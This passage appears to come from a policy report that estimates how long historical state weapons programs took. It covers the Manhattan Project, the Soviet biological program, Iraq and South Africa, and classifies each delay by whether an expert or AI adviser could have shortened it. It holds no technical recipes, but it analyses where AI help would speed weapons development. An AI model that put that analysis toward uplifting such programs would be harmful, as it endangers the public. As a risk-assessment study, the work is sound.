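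An adviser could have corrected the graphite error in a sentence. This would probably have raised Germany's chance of building a reactor, but a bomb also required a government willing to pay for one. German physicists did not use their April 1942 result to argue for a much larger program, and the government soon gave the work a lower priority. Gosling likewise blames the government's failure to form a coherent strategy. Nazi policy had also driven out about half of the country's nuclear physicists who had published before 1933. The correction therefore counts as a change in Germany's chance of success, perhaps a modest one.

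The other programs ran into shortages sooner. Britain had excellent theorists but could not spare the resources to build the plants while fighting for survival, so it joined the American effort. Japan had about 100 researchers but lacked uranium, and could not keep the work a priority as other materials ran short. The German invasion of 1941 set the Soviet program back sharply, and two years later it had about 20 scientists and little uranium.

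Ord relies heavily on two histories by Richard Rhodes and rates the difficulty of each step by his own judgement. The five countries were at war and had different industries and enemies, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one cause. The comparison does show that knowing a correct fact was seldom enough. Of the five, only the United States combined the science with large enough plants.

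### Did production set the date?

There is a strong case that the supply of fissile material set the pace of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos settled the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945 and was so confident in it that it planned no test, but the bomb was not ready for use until the summer, while Oak Ridge continued enriching uranium for it. The plutonium bomb also had to wait for its material. At Hanford, 17 months passed between breaking ground for the first reactor's water plant and the arrival of the first plutonium at Los Alamos, and it took three more months for deliveries to become substantial. On this view, better physics would have produced finished designs before there was enough uranium or plutonium to build them.

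The engineers had to design the plants before the research was complete, and this delayed production. When estimates of the fissile material needed for a bomb rose, Groves enlarged Oak Ridge. The electromagnetic plant began operating without a pilot plant to test the process first. Between October and December 1943, its first unit suffered leaks, failed welds and short circuits until Groves shut it down. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. People who already understood the process could have avoided some of these problems.

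Both readings are right about part of the record. Once the plants were under way, their output largely determined when a weapon could be ready. Part of the time it took to reach that output was nevertheless knowledge-limited, because it went into choosing processes, enlarging plants and finding faults. The record does not allow an exact division, but it does allow a rough classification of the main delays:

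| Delay | Length | Effect on the finishing date | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start under the Uranium Committee | 1939 to late 1941 | Probably large | Organisational and knowledge-limited |
| Army hesitation over sites and priorities | Summer of 1942 | Probably small | Organisational |
| Low estimates of the fissile material needed | Revised in 1942 and 1943 | Uncertain | Knowledge-limited |
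| Barrier for gaseous diffusion | Nearly three years | Uncertain; other plants made up much of it | Knowledge-limited, mostly tacit |
| Faults at the electromagnetic plant | Four months | Uncertain | Knowledge-limited, then material-limited during repairs |
| Change of plutonium weapon design | One year | Two and a half months at most | Knowledge-limited |
| Shutdown at Hanford | Less than three months | Probably some weeks | Knowledge-limited |
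| Building the plants and accumulating fissile material | 1943 to 1945 | Largely set the date | Material-limited |

The classification also depends on the starting date. If we count from December 1942, the first two rows drop out, and with them most of the organisational delay. If we count from the discovery of fission, the slow start may be the most serious delay, and a written answer alone did not end it.

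## Biopreparat: large resources and slow transfer of skill

The Soviet biological weapons program lost years to problems that others in the program had already solved. Some of those years still count as knowledge-limited delay, but only because the solutions did not reach the people who needed them. The Manhattan Project's scientists, by contrast, often needed answers that nobody had yet found.

### From the decree of 1971 to Yeltsin's order

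The Soviet Union's Revolutionary Military Council secretly ordered work on biological weapons in 1928, and the resulting program produced some. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the program was making little progress by the late 1960s, probably because most senior officers thought nuclear weapons far superior and because decades of political interference had left Soviet biology weak. One of the scientists later claimed that the military command had considered closing the program.

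Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped revive the Soviet biological weapons program. He argued that the country needed new genetic engineering techniques for its weapons. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in such weapons and wanted political power and money for the scientists he favoured. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Communist Party's Central Committee would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work was continuing.

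A secret 1971 decree started the modern program. Zilinskas writes that the same decree ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, attributes Biopreparat's creation to a 1973 decree. Both could be right if the first decree ordered the organisation's creation and the second set it up.

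| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1971 | A secret decree starts the modern program |
| 1972 | The Soviet Union signs the convention banning biological weapons |
| 1973 | A second decree establishes Biopreparat |
| 1979 | An accident closes a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, and its work moves to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan |
| Early 1980s | Stepnogorsk completes a production process |
| 1987 | Mikhail Gorbachev approves a five-year plan costing about a billion dollars |
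| Late 1980s | Large-scale testing of the resulting weapon |
| 1989 | The first senior scientist defects to the West |
| 1992 | Boris Yeltsin admits that the program existed and orders it to stop |

The end date is less certain than it appears in the table. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says only that the work continued under the Russian government "at least into the 1990s".

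By these dates, the modern program needed about ten years to complete a production process and at least fifteen to reach large-scale testing. Neither figure is a clean baseline, because the staff could build on an older program that had already made weapons of the same general type. The new ambition was to make weapons based on genetically engineered organisms. The program produced none in its last twenty years, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar who interviewed former participants. She makes this claim in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), where four reviewers discuss her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and she replies. Better knowledge could only have raised the chance of achieving that ambition.

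### Who counted the staff

Smithson estimates that the program employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 sites. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the Ministry of Defence and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture. The total is just over half of the Manhattan Project's peak employment, but the Manhattan Project stayed near its peak only briefly, while the modern Soviet program lasted two decades. Many Biopreparat sites also made medicines and veterinary products, so some of these people presumably spent part of their time on those.

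The staff figures rely heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, though Smithson also cites outside researchers. Alibek was in a position to know how many people his own organisation employed, and Smithson counts him among the few with access to information about the whole program. Zilinskas is more cautious. He writes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and that its scientists learned much of what they knew about the military side from colleagues in uniform. Russia still keeps the documents secret, and the officers who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. The figure for the military staff is therefore probably less reliable than the figure for Biopreparat.

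Historians dispute some claims about the weapons. The standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn, rejects the claim that the Soviet Union put a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles into service. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, calls it the most comprehensive single account but not a definitive one. The book could describe only two weapons, and Carus finds it hard to believe that so large a program produced so little. The record is much fuller on laboratories than on weapons, which is a problem for a baseline that is supposed to end with a usable weapon.

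### Moving a weapon to Stepnogorsk

In 1979 an accident at the military plant in Sverdlovsk released a pathogen over part of the city and several villages. The authorities closed the plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan, describes what followed in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026).

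Stepnogorsk received extensive written protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but its staff could not produce it. They overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to Stepnogorsk's equipment, local conditions and staff skills then took "three additional years" of experiments and tests. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. When another Soviet weapon was transferred to a different plant, the staff there also failed until the weapon's designers came in person.

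The three years of adaptation seem to fall within the five, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the five years both to gaps in knowledge and to the difficulty of adapting the process, but this is not quite clear. On that reading, the first phase took about two years. If the three years came afterwards, the transfer took eight. The dates favour the shorter total if the transfer began after the 1979 accident, because eight years would then end in 1987 at the earliest, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote in 2016 that Stepnogorsk completed the process in the early 1980s. If some of the work had moved there before the accident, the dates would fit either reading.

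On the shorter reading, Stepnogorsk comes close to a direct comparison of written advice with help in person. The staff had good written instructions from the start and still failed. Experienced colleagues did help, and if they had come on the first day they might have saved up to two of the five years, though probably somewhat less because the staff would still have needed time to learn.

The other three years are harder to classify. By the strict test they are knowledge-limited, because someone who already knew how the process would behave at Stepnogorsk could have saved most of them. But even the designers knew only how it behaved at their own institute, and the staff had to discover the rest by experiment. A good adviser might have reduced the number of rounds by suggesting better experiments or reading the results more quickly, but that would have saved much less time than the strict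 test implies.

The failure of written protocols also doesn't show that an adviser working in text would have failed, because an adviser, unlike a protocol, can ask what went wrong and suggest a remedy. However, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that people without the relevant skills could judge an AI model's answers.

There are two reasons not to treat Stepnogorsk as a typical transfer. First, the product may not have been finished. Zilinskas describes Sverdlovsk as a site for mass production, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told her reviewers that the weapon was still under development in 1979. If she is right, part of the five years went on work that would have been necessary anywhere, and the case overstates how much time the move added. Second, few people have studied the transfer. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, examines a former production facility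 in Kazakhstan and likewise finds that a useful weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and buildings. But Vogel is also Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

### Secrecy

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention made the program illegal, and the Soviet Union classified it more highly than its nuclear weapons. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists, describes four levels of access. At the first level, most recruits thought they were taking ordinary research jobs and were surprised when managers told them not to talk to the scientists in neighbouring laboratories. At the second, they were told that their research was only meant to defend the country against an American program. At the third, officials admitted that the work was offensive, and at the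 fourth they described particular weapons and some of the links between projects. Few people knew everything their own institute was doing.

An expert adviser could have answered general questions about microbiology in place of the colleague next door, because those answers were available outside the program. The adviser could not have supplied the program's own results, which were secret and existed nowhere else. The scientist would also have needed permission to describe the problem to the adviser, probably from the same officials who had forbidden the conversation with the colleague. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that advances at the more innovative facilities did not spread to the others. An adviser could have spread them only if allowed to see the work at every facility, and a government willing to allow that could have let scientists at different facilities talk to each other instead.

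The officials sometimes relaxed these rules. When a project needed special knowledge, for instance to increase production, they allowed a small group of experts to help, according to Kavita Berger's book review *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2015). The visit to Stepnogorsk looks like one of these exceptions. The experts already worked for the Soviet state and could have come sooner to provide the skill the staff lacked, so the first phase of the delay there was partly organisational.

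### False reports

Managers throughout the Soviet economy falsified production records because they could not meet the targets in the five-year plans. Weapons scientists had a further reason to cheat, which was to avoid punishment for slow progress. According to Berger, some told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that people had invented results for this reason, while others had followed orders they knew to be unrealistic. The KGB placed agents in the facilities to report on progress, which probably made failures harder to admit.

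An adviser would have done little about the invented results, because advice based on them would concern an experiment that never happened. A careful expert might have noticed that the figures looked too good, but the scientists who invented them already knew they were false, and their superiors, who did not know, had made it dangerous to tell them.

### Lysenko and the loss of genetics

In the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to persuade Stalin that his farming methods would double or triple harvests. He rejected the accepted theory of inheritance, and the state banned biologists from teaching or using it. Khrushchev also supported him, so the ban lasted until Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. Lysenko's followers kept many senior posts after that. Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

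Until 1964 the Soviet delay was organisational, and better knowledge would have removed almost none of it. The correct theory was in foreign textbooks, and many Soviet biologists knew it. The state removed a large number of competent scientists, and some directors of physics and chemistry institutes protected others by hiring them under false pretences. An adviser who explained genetics to the government in 1950 would have been repeating what it had already forbidden people to say.

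After 1964 the state allowed genetics but had too few people who could practise it. A good adviser could then have helped a great deal with both the theory and the choice of what to study first, though laboratory skill would have taken longer. The modern program began in 1971, so a baseline that starts then includes only years when outside knowledge could help. Starting in 1928 would add about three decades when outside knowledge mostly could not help.

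### Did skill and organisation set the pace?

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), an article with the same main title as her later book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a program can gather all the information and expertise it needs and still fail. Part of her reason is that living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so each stage between the laboratory and the weapon requires skill that comes from practice. Some of this skill belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up. Whether a program builds up skill and spreads it depends on how its managers organise the work, and on political support, money and foreign help. Secret programs do worst because secrecy keeps people apart.

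Two facts about the Soviet program support her view. It began twenty years before the American one by her count, or fifteen by Zilinskas's dates, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same. The Soviet government then greatly expanded the program, but it still produced no weapon based on engineered organisms. If buildings, staff and money had been the limiting factors, the expansion should have sped up progress.

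The comparison with the United States is suggestive but rough. American scientists could talk to colleagues in other institutes, universities and allied countries, which fits her argument. But they also had wartime help from Britain and Canada, while the Soviet program went through Stalin's purges and a German invasion. Free discussion was also not enough for the American program, which lacked steady political support and after almost three decades had not produced a weapon that met the military's needs.

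The expansion after 1971 is hard to interpret because there is no well-run program to compare it with. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in the 2016 roundtable, writes that the Soviet program had so many problems that he wonders how it produced anything useful, so he doesn't accept it as a good test of whether genetic engineering can lead to new weapons. His objection also applies to timing, because if everything went wrong at once, the record can't show how much of the delay came from lost skill and how much from false reports or bad planning.

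Jacques Hymans, whose work on mismanaged nuclear programs makes him a sympathetic reader, raises two further problems. The first is that the book never clearly defines success. In his view, the 1979 accident might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city, yet the book dates large-scale testing of the weapon to the late 1980s. He suspects that causing mass death is easier than meeting an army's demand for a weapon that is predictable and safe for its own troops.

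Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that her book does define a working weapon, in a footnote, as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. She says that the release at Sverdlovsk was an accident involving an unfinished product, and that an organism alone is not a weapon. Her definition is reasonable for a history of military programs, but Hymans's point matters more for AI thresholds that concern the number of deaths. A group that cared less about predictability than the Soviet army did might finish sooner, so a baseline taken from the army's tests could overstate the time such a group would need.

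Hymans also asks how such a badly run program accomplished anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation let its scientists avoid the worst interference from Moscow, while scientists in Iraq's much smaller program could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this explanation, arguing that the KGB, the party and the state-run trade unions had people in every facility. She credits the successes to directors and politicians who found ways around the system. One former director told her that he had shielded his facility from political pressure and let his scientists solve problems together, though he had an obvious interest in remembering it that way.

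These two explanations are closer than the exchange suggests. A director can shield a facility more easily when officials in Moscow are far away and have dozens of other facilities to watch. Fragmentation may therefore have kept good results from spreading while protecting the people who produced them. If so, a historian can't simply subtract the delay that fragmentation caused, because a more centralised program might have lost some of its best work.

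The program eventually worked, which is the strongest evidence against reading too much into its failures. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own definition, the Soviet Union had biological weapons, and it could produce agents for them in very large quantities. Poor organisation made the weapons slower to develop and more expensive but did not prevent them. The same faults might stop a program with a few hundred staff altogether, because it could not waste people and money for decades as the Soviet government could.

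### The delays by class

Only the Stepnogorsk transfer has a duration that can be divided between causes, so a knowledge-limited share cannot be calculated for the whole program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also mentions power shortages and other failures of the Soviet economy, which no technical adviser could have fixed.

| Delay | Length | Class | What an expert adviser could have removed |
|---|---|---|---|
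| Ban on genetics | 1930s to 1964 | Organisational | Almost nothing |
| Catching up in molecular biology | From 1964 into the 1970s or later | Knowledge-limited, partly tacit | Probably a large part |
| Loss of military interest | Late 1960s | Organisational | Little, though a well-connected scientist helped to end it |
| Stepnogorsk, before the staff had the skill | About two years, on the likelier reading | Knowledge-limited (tacit) and organisational | Up to two years in person; much less in writing |
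| Stepnogorsk, adapting the process | Three years | Knowledge-limited, but only local experiments could supply the answer | Some rounds of experiments |
| Secrecy between laboratories and institutes | Throughout | Organisational | A small part, where the answer was known outside |
| False reports | Throughout | Organisational | Very little |
| Power cuts and shortages | Unknown | Material-limited | Nothing |

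## Iraq before 1991: several programs under one government

In the 1980s Iraq pursued nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under one ruler, Saddam Hussein, who paid for them with oil money and kept them secret. By the end of the decade his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, controlled most of the work. Yet Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale, filled a small number of biological weapons that would probably have performed badly, and never built a nuclear weapon. Comparing these programs holds the government roughly constant, unlike a comparison between countries. But some of the technologies are harder than others, and Saddam needed some of the weapons much sooner.

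After the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's nuclear sites. UNSCOM, a United Nations commission, inspected its other weapons sites until UNMOVIC replaced it in 1999. Iraq hid a great deal from the inspectors until 1995, when Kamel defected to Jordan and the government handed over a large part of its archives. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country again after the 2003 invasion.

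### The nuclear program from Osirak to the Gulf War

On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a chapter of what became known as the Duelfer report (2004), gives the main dates that followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1982 | Iraq's atomic energy commission sets up an office to research uranium enrichment |
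| April 1987 | A team under Kamel studies what a weapons program would require |
| August 1987 | One enrichment group leaves the commission, reports directly to Kamel and begins work on centrifuges |
| Late 1987 | Iraq starts building a large electromagnetic enrichment plant |
| August 1988 | German engineers bring centrifuge designs to Baghdad; Iraq starts building a weapons development site |
| November 1988 | The rest of the program moves to Kamel's ministry |
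| August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait and then begins a crash effort to build one weapon |
| January 1991 | The Gulf War air campaign begins |

The office that opened in 1982 had several hundred staff at most. It studied various enrichment methods for five years, and the Iraq Survey Group writes that Iraq began to make decisions and take "serious steps" only near the end of the 1980–1988 war with Iran. When the Gulf War stopped the program, it had run for nine years counting from the office's opening, but less than four counting from Kamel's study.

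By 1991 Iraq's nuclear weapons program had several thousand staff, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Their count of workers may include people in factories that served the program only part of the time, which would explain some of the gap. They value the program's equipment and personnel over the decade at $5 billion to $10 billion.

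Iraq considered nearly every known way of enriching uranium. The American government later counted four technologies for making plutonium and enriched uranium, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. The Manhattan Project had the resources to build full-scale plants for several routes at once. For most of the 1980s Iraq had only a few hundred people to divide among its routes, so pursuing several at once is more likely to have slowed it down. From August 1987 to November 1988 its enrichment groups also belonged to different organisations. The Iraq Survey Group does not say how much this delayed the work.

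### Foreign help

The centrifuge group made slow progress in its first year. In August 1988 German engineers presented European design data, which the group copied immediately. More engineers followed, along with documents based on the technology of Urenco, a European enrichment company. Iraq also signed contracts with European firms for manufacturing technology and equipment. By early 1991 the group had one centrifuge running on a test stand and was putting up buildings for a small set of centrifuges.

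The designs gave Iraq explicit knowledge and, according to the Iraq Survey Group, sped up the work. But two and a half years later Iraq was still far from having a working centrifuge plant. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, said that Iraq had the blueprints and the knowledge but lagged in engineering, partly because it had trouble getting equipment from abroad (acamedia.info). His judgement suggests that by 1991 the remaining delay came from a lack of both equipment and manufacturing skill.

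This help belongs in Iraq's baseline because Iraq got it without AI. An AI model that supplied equally good designs in August 1987 would have saved the centrifuge group up to a year, but it might not have saved the whole program any time, because Iraq was relying mainly on the electromagnetic plant. A model that helped the staff make components and diagnose faults after 1988 could have saved more time, but how much depends on how long the staff spent waiting for equipment, which nobody has established.

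### The crash effort of 1990

After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations imposed an economic embargo, and Iraq decided to build one nuclear weapon as fast as it could. It planned to seize the IAEA-supervised uranium fuel from its research reactors and enrich some of it further.

This plan would have spared Iraq most of the work of producing fissile material, but it still ran into what the Iraq Survey Group calls "numerous obstacles" in enrichment, in recovering the uranium from the fuel, and in weapon design. Brown and colleagues' hypothetical state likewise saves little time by buying its fissile material. Iraq was in a worse position in 1990 because some of its material still needed processing and its other preparations were less advanced.

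The crash effort lasted about five months before the war ended it, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it would have succeeded in a year or two.

### How far Iraq was from a weapon

Published estimates of the time Iraq still needed to build a nuclear weapon range from six months to ten years. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives several in a guide that draws on a 1997 IAEA report. Others come from the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* and the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The Wisconsin Project's article reports the views of American intelligence analysts before the war and of a physicist named Hashim after it.

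| What Iraq would have built | Estimate | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| One device from seized reactor fuel | 6 to 24 months after a decision to concentrate on it | FAS |
| One or two weapons from seized fuel | 1991 at the earliest | Washington Institute |
| One crude device in a crash program | Less than a year, as analysts saw it before the war | Wisconsin Project |
| A first weapon from home-made material | 1991, by Iraq's own plan | FAS |
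| The same | Late 1992 at the earliest | FAS |
| The same | Roughly two more years | Middle East Policy Council |
| A "reasonably sophisticated" weapon | 1993 or 1994 | Wisconsin Project, quoting Hashim |
| A small arsenal | The mid-1990s | Washington Institute |
| Weapons in series | 5 to 10 years, as analysts saw it before the war | Wisconsin Project |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare estimates of the same thing. The analysts who said before the war that Iraq needed at least five years meant five years to produce weapons in series. Five years from 1990 is the mid-1990s, when the Washington Institute expected Iraq to have a small arsenal. Government experts conceded after the war that the program was far more advanced than those analysts had thought, but the shortest date in the analysts' range was not far off the later estimates.

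The estimators also had different evidence. Before the inspections, the press had speculated about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had "no hard information" about it. Much more came out after Kamel defected in 1995. But according to an IAEA assessment reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Iraq's lack of openness left uncertainties about how much foreign help the program had received and about some of its achievements. Without knowing how much of the progress came from foreign help, it is hard to predict how fast Iraq would have moved after an embargo cut that help off.

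The largest remaining difference is how smoothly each estimator expected the work to go. In early 1991 the electromagnetic plant was still being brought into service and had produced micrograms of enriched uranium, when a weapon needs kilograms. Faults delayed the similar plant at Oak Ridge by four months, even though the Manhattan Project had far more money and engineers than Iraq. Iraq was also clearly going to miss its own target of 1991. Late 1992 is therefore best read as the date if nearly everything had gone well, and 1993 or later looks more likely.

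### Chemical weapons

The chemical program was the only one whose weapons Iraq used in quantity. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) traces it to a small army laboratory of 1971. Iraq began building production plants in 1975 but stopped in 1978, when it closed the institute running the program. It started again in 1981 because it was facing defeat by Iran, and by the end of 1984 it had made hundreds of tons of chemical agents. By 1991 it had filled about 130,000 munitions and, by its own account, used more than 101,000 of them in combat. The program had top priority, its own finances and what UNMOVIC calls "an extraordinary degree of authority". Its staff mostly copied foreign methods and experimented to fill gaps in the published sources. The agents they made were good enough for immediate use in war but too poor to stockpile, and Iraq was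 still trying to fix this in 1991.

### The biological program: a late start and a fast finish

Iraq's first attempt at biological weapons began in the 1970s under the same institute, which the intelligence services controlled. The government closed the institute in 1978, citing poor results. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* (1998) suggests that Iraq may then have suspended work on weapons for the military until 1985. It also reports that in 1984 the government imprisoned four senior managers for making too little progress. UNMOVIC found that some biological work continued after the closure, but had no evidence to show whether it concerned weapons.

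Smithson dates the restart of the biological program to 1983. According to UNMOVIC, the head of the chemical program expressed interest that year, but practical work began only in 1985, with a small group at his main site. Its leader, Rihab Taha, had only recently finished her doctorate in Britain.

The program then advanced quickly. In mid-1987 the group moved to an intelligence research centre and gained staff and equipment. Between March and December 1988 Iraq built a dedicated production site, Al Hakam, which began production early in 1989. After the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel ordered a crash program to fill weapons. By mid-January 1991, less than six years after the group had formed, Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

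Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on Iraq's biological weapons program, based on interviews with inspectors and on UNMOVIC's figure of more than 2,000 people for the chemical, biological and missile programs together. This is less than one percent of the staff she gives for the Soviet program. But the Iraqi program got substantial help from other parts of the government. The chemical program lent it laboratories and later supplied munitions, and Kamel's ministry took over civilian plants for it. UNMOVIC credits central management for this sharing, which secrecy often prevented in the Soviet program.

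#### Poor weapons

The weapons were poor. Smithson writes that they would probably have killed the agent or spread it badly. The commander of Iraq's missile force regarded the biological warheads as weapons of terror with no military use. UNSCOM's inspectors concluded from the mixed results of Iraq's last tests that it was years away from being able to spread an agent effectively. The baseline is therefore under six years or closer to ten, depending on what counts as a usable weapon, a question Hymans and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dispute in the Soviet case.

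Haste explains some of this. Kamel decided only in November 1990 to use munitions that Iraq had developed for chemical weapons, which left about two months to adapt them. A good adviser could have pointed out at least some of the faults, but the staff would still have needed time to build and test something better.

Recruitment may also explain some of it. In the 1970s Iraq attracted top graduates to the program by offering foreign travel and study. By the mid-1980s, Smithson writes, loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party mattered more than high grades and technical skill. UNMOVIC describes the military industries overall as recruiting the most talented young scientists and engineers, so the change may have been smaller in the other programs. But the well-qualified recruits of the 1970s had produced little, while their successors filled weapons within six years. Merit evidently did not determine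 the program's speed, though it may have affected the quality of its weapons.

Officials also approved projects that they may not have understood. One scientist persuaded the program to make weapons with a toxin that can take 40 years to cause disease, a choice that bewildered the inspectors. An adviser could have explained the drawback in a sentence if the officials had asked, but the scientist who proposed the project had little reason to ask for them.

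### Why the nuclear program took so long

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability in 1991 despite "gross inefficiencies" in the program. Her later book on Iraq and Libya attributes much of the delay to weak oversight and management. In her account, Saddam lacked institutions for monitoring his scientists' progress, and the program could drift because nobody above it forced a choice.

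The five years before 1987 fit this explanation well. A few hundred people studied enrichment, but Iraq did not commit to a large plant until Kamel took an interest. It then began building one within months. No new discovery prompted the decision. The Americans had used the electromagnetic method more than forty years earlier.

The war with Iran is another possible explanation for the nuclear program's five years of study, because it took money and industrial capacity that the program would have needed. But during the same war, the government built up chemical weapons production from almost nothing in about three years, so it could evidently push a program hard when it wanted the result. That makes a general shortage of money or competence a less convincing explanation for the slow nuclear work. Chemical weapons are much easier to make than nuclear ones, however, so the comparison doesn't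 prove that a better-managed nuclear program would have finished in the 1980s.

The later speed-up is harder to credit to management alone. Kamel took control in stages between 1987 and 1989, the war ended in August 1988, and the German engineers arrived that same month, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

Hymans blames Saddam's interference instead. Both faults may have occurred, with neglect in the early 1980s and interference later. An AI model that could assess the scientists' reports might have helped with the neglect, but probably not with the interference.

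#### Bombing

The best-known explanation for why Iraq had no bomb by 1991 is that Israel's 1981 strike destroyed a reactor that might have let Iraq try to produce plutonium. The Iraq Survey Group writes that the loss forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that this route was harder and took longer.

But she also argues that Iraq had no covert weapons program until the strike provoked one. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq had meant to use the reactor to build up know-how for a later, more suitable one. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike substantially delayed Iraq, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped for making plutonium. If they are right, Israel closed off a route that Iraq was not yet seriously using and gave it a reason to spend more on another. On balance,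 the strike could have either delayed or accelerated Iraq's progress, and it does not explain why Iraq then took five years to choose a method.

The 1991 bombing cut Iraq's nuclear program short. It destroyed most of the main nuclear sites, and Saddam ended the program that year.

#### Sanctions and export controls

The embargo of August 1990 can explain only what happened in the last five months. Export controls had been in force longer. UNMOVIC, which did not cover the nuclear program, writes that export licensing "significantly slowed down and limited" Iraq's purchases before 1991 but never stopped them.

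The biological program is the clearest example. In 1988 foreign suppliers could not get licences to sell it large production equipment. It used smaller equipment already in Iraq and began production at Al Hakam early in 1989, so the refusals limited its scale more than they delayed it. Iraq also told the inspectors that other refusals had stopped its work on a longer-lasting product.

#### Expertise

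Iraq had enough trained people, having sent many students abroad from the mid-1970s for advanced degrees in the subjects its weapons programs needed, but it lacked experience with particular technologies. The slow first year of the centrifuge group shows this, and Ekeus's remark about engineering also suggests it. Inexperience probably became the main problem only after 1987. Before then, the staff were mostly not building anything large, so they had little chance to gain the experience or to find out that they needed it.

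Of these explanations, weak management best explains the early years of the nuclear program, while equipment and engineering skill better explain the later years. Export controls seem to have mattered throughout, but less than Iraq's own indecision.

### The delays by class

If Iraq had finished a nuclear weapon in late 1992, the earliest date in the FAS guide, the program would have taken almost eleven years from January 1982, nearly half of them before Kamel's study of April 1987. By the strict test, some of those early years might count as knowledge-limited, because an adviser could have told the staff in 1982 which enrichment method suited Iraq. But that advice would have saved time only if the government had been willing to pay for a plant, and there is little sign that it was before 1987. Kamel's study and late 1992 are about five and a half years apart, close to the five years that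 Brown and colleagues' well-informed hypothetical state needs.

| Program | Delay | Length | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Loss of the Osirak reactor | Uncertain; may have sped Iraq up | Material-limited |
| Nuclear | Study of enrichment without a commitment to build | About five years | Mainly organisational |
| Nuclear | Effort divided among several enrichment routes | Unknown | Knowledge-limited and organisational |
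| Nuclear | Centrifuge work before the German designs | One year, probably off the critical path | Knowledge-limited |
| Nuclear | Building enrichment plants and getting them to work | From late 1987; unfinished in 1991 | Material-limited and knowledge-limited (tacit) |
| Biological | From the closure of the first institute to the new group | About seven years | Organisational |
| Biological | Refusal of export licences | Short for production; work on a longer-lasting product stopped | Material-limited |
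| Biological | Weapons that would not have worked well | "Years" still to go in 1991 | Knowledge-limited, partly tacit |
| Chemical | Production plants left unfinished | 1978 to 1981 | Organisational |
| Chemical | Products too poor to store | Unsolved in 1991 | Mainly knowledge-limited |

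## South Africa: a small nuclear program that succeeded and a biological one that did little

South Africa built six nuclear weapons for about $200 million, according to the official who later oversaw their dismantling. Iraq spent at least 25 times as much, by Davis and Kay's estimate, and built none. South Africa had trained scientists and a modest budget, and foreign governments increasingly refused to trade with it. That makes it the closest documented match for the "moderately resourced state programs" in Anthropic's 2025 threshold. From 1981 the government also ran Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological program. It made tons of tear gas and small amounts of poison for killing the government's opponents, but apparently no biological weapon that an army could use.

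### Uranium and devices, 1969 to 1991

In 1969 South African researchers got encouraging laboratory results with their own process for enriching uranium. The government approved a pilot plant, which also supplied the uranium for its weapons. The dates below come from a conference paper by Stumpf (1995), the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation.

| Year | Work on devices | Enriched uranium |
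|---|---|---|
| 1971 | A minister approves a preliminary study of nuclear explosives for civil engineering | Construction of the pilot plant begins |
| 1974 | The study finds them feasible; the government approves development and a test site | The first part of the plant starts up |
| 1977 | The first full-scale device is ready, without its uranium; the government abandons the test site | The whole plant is running by March |
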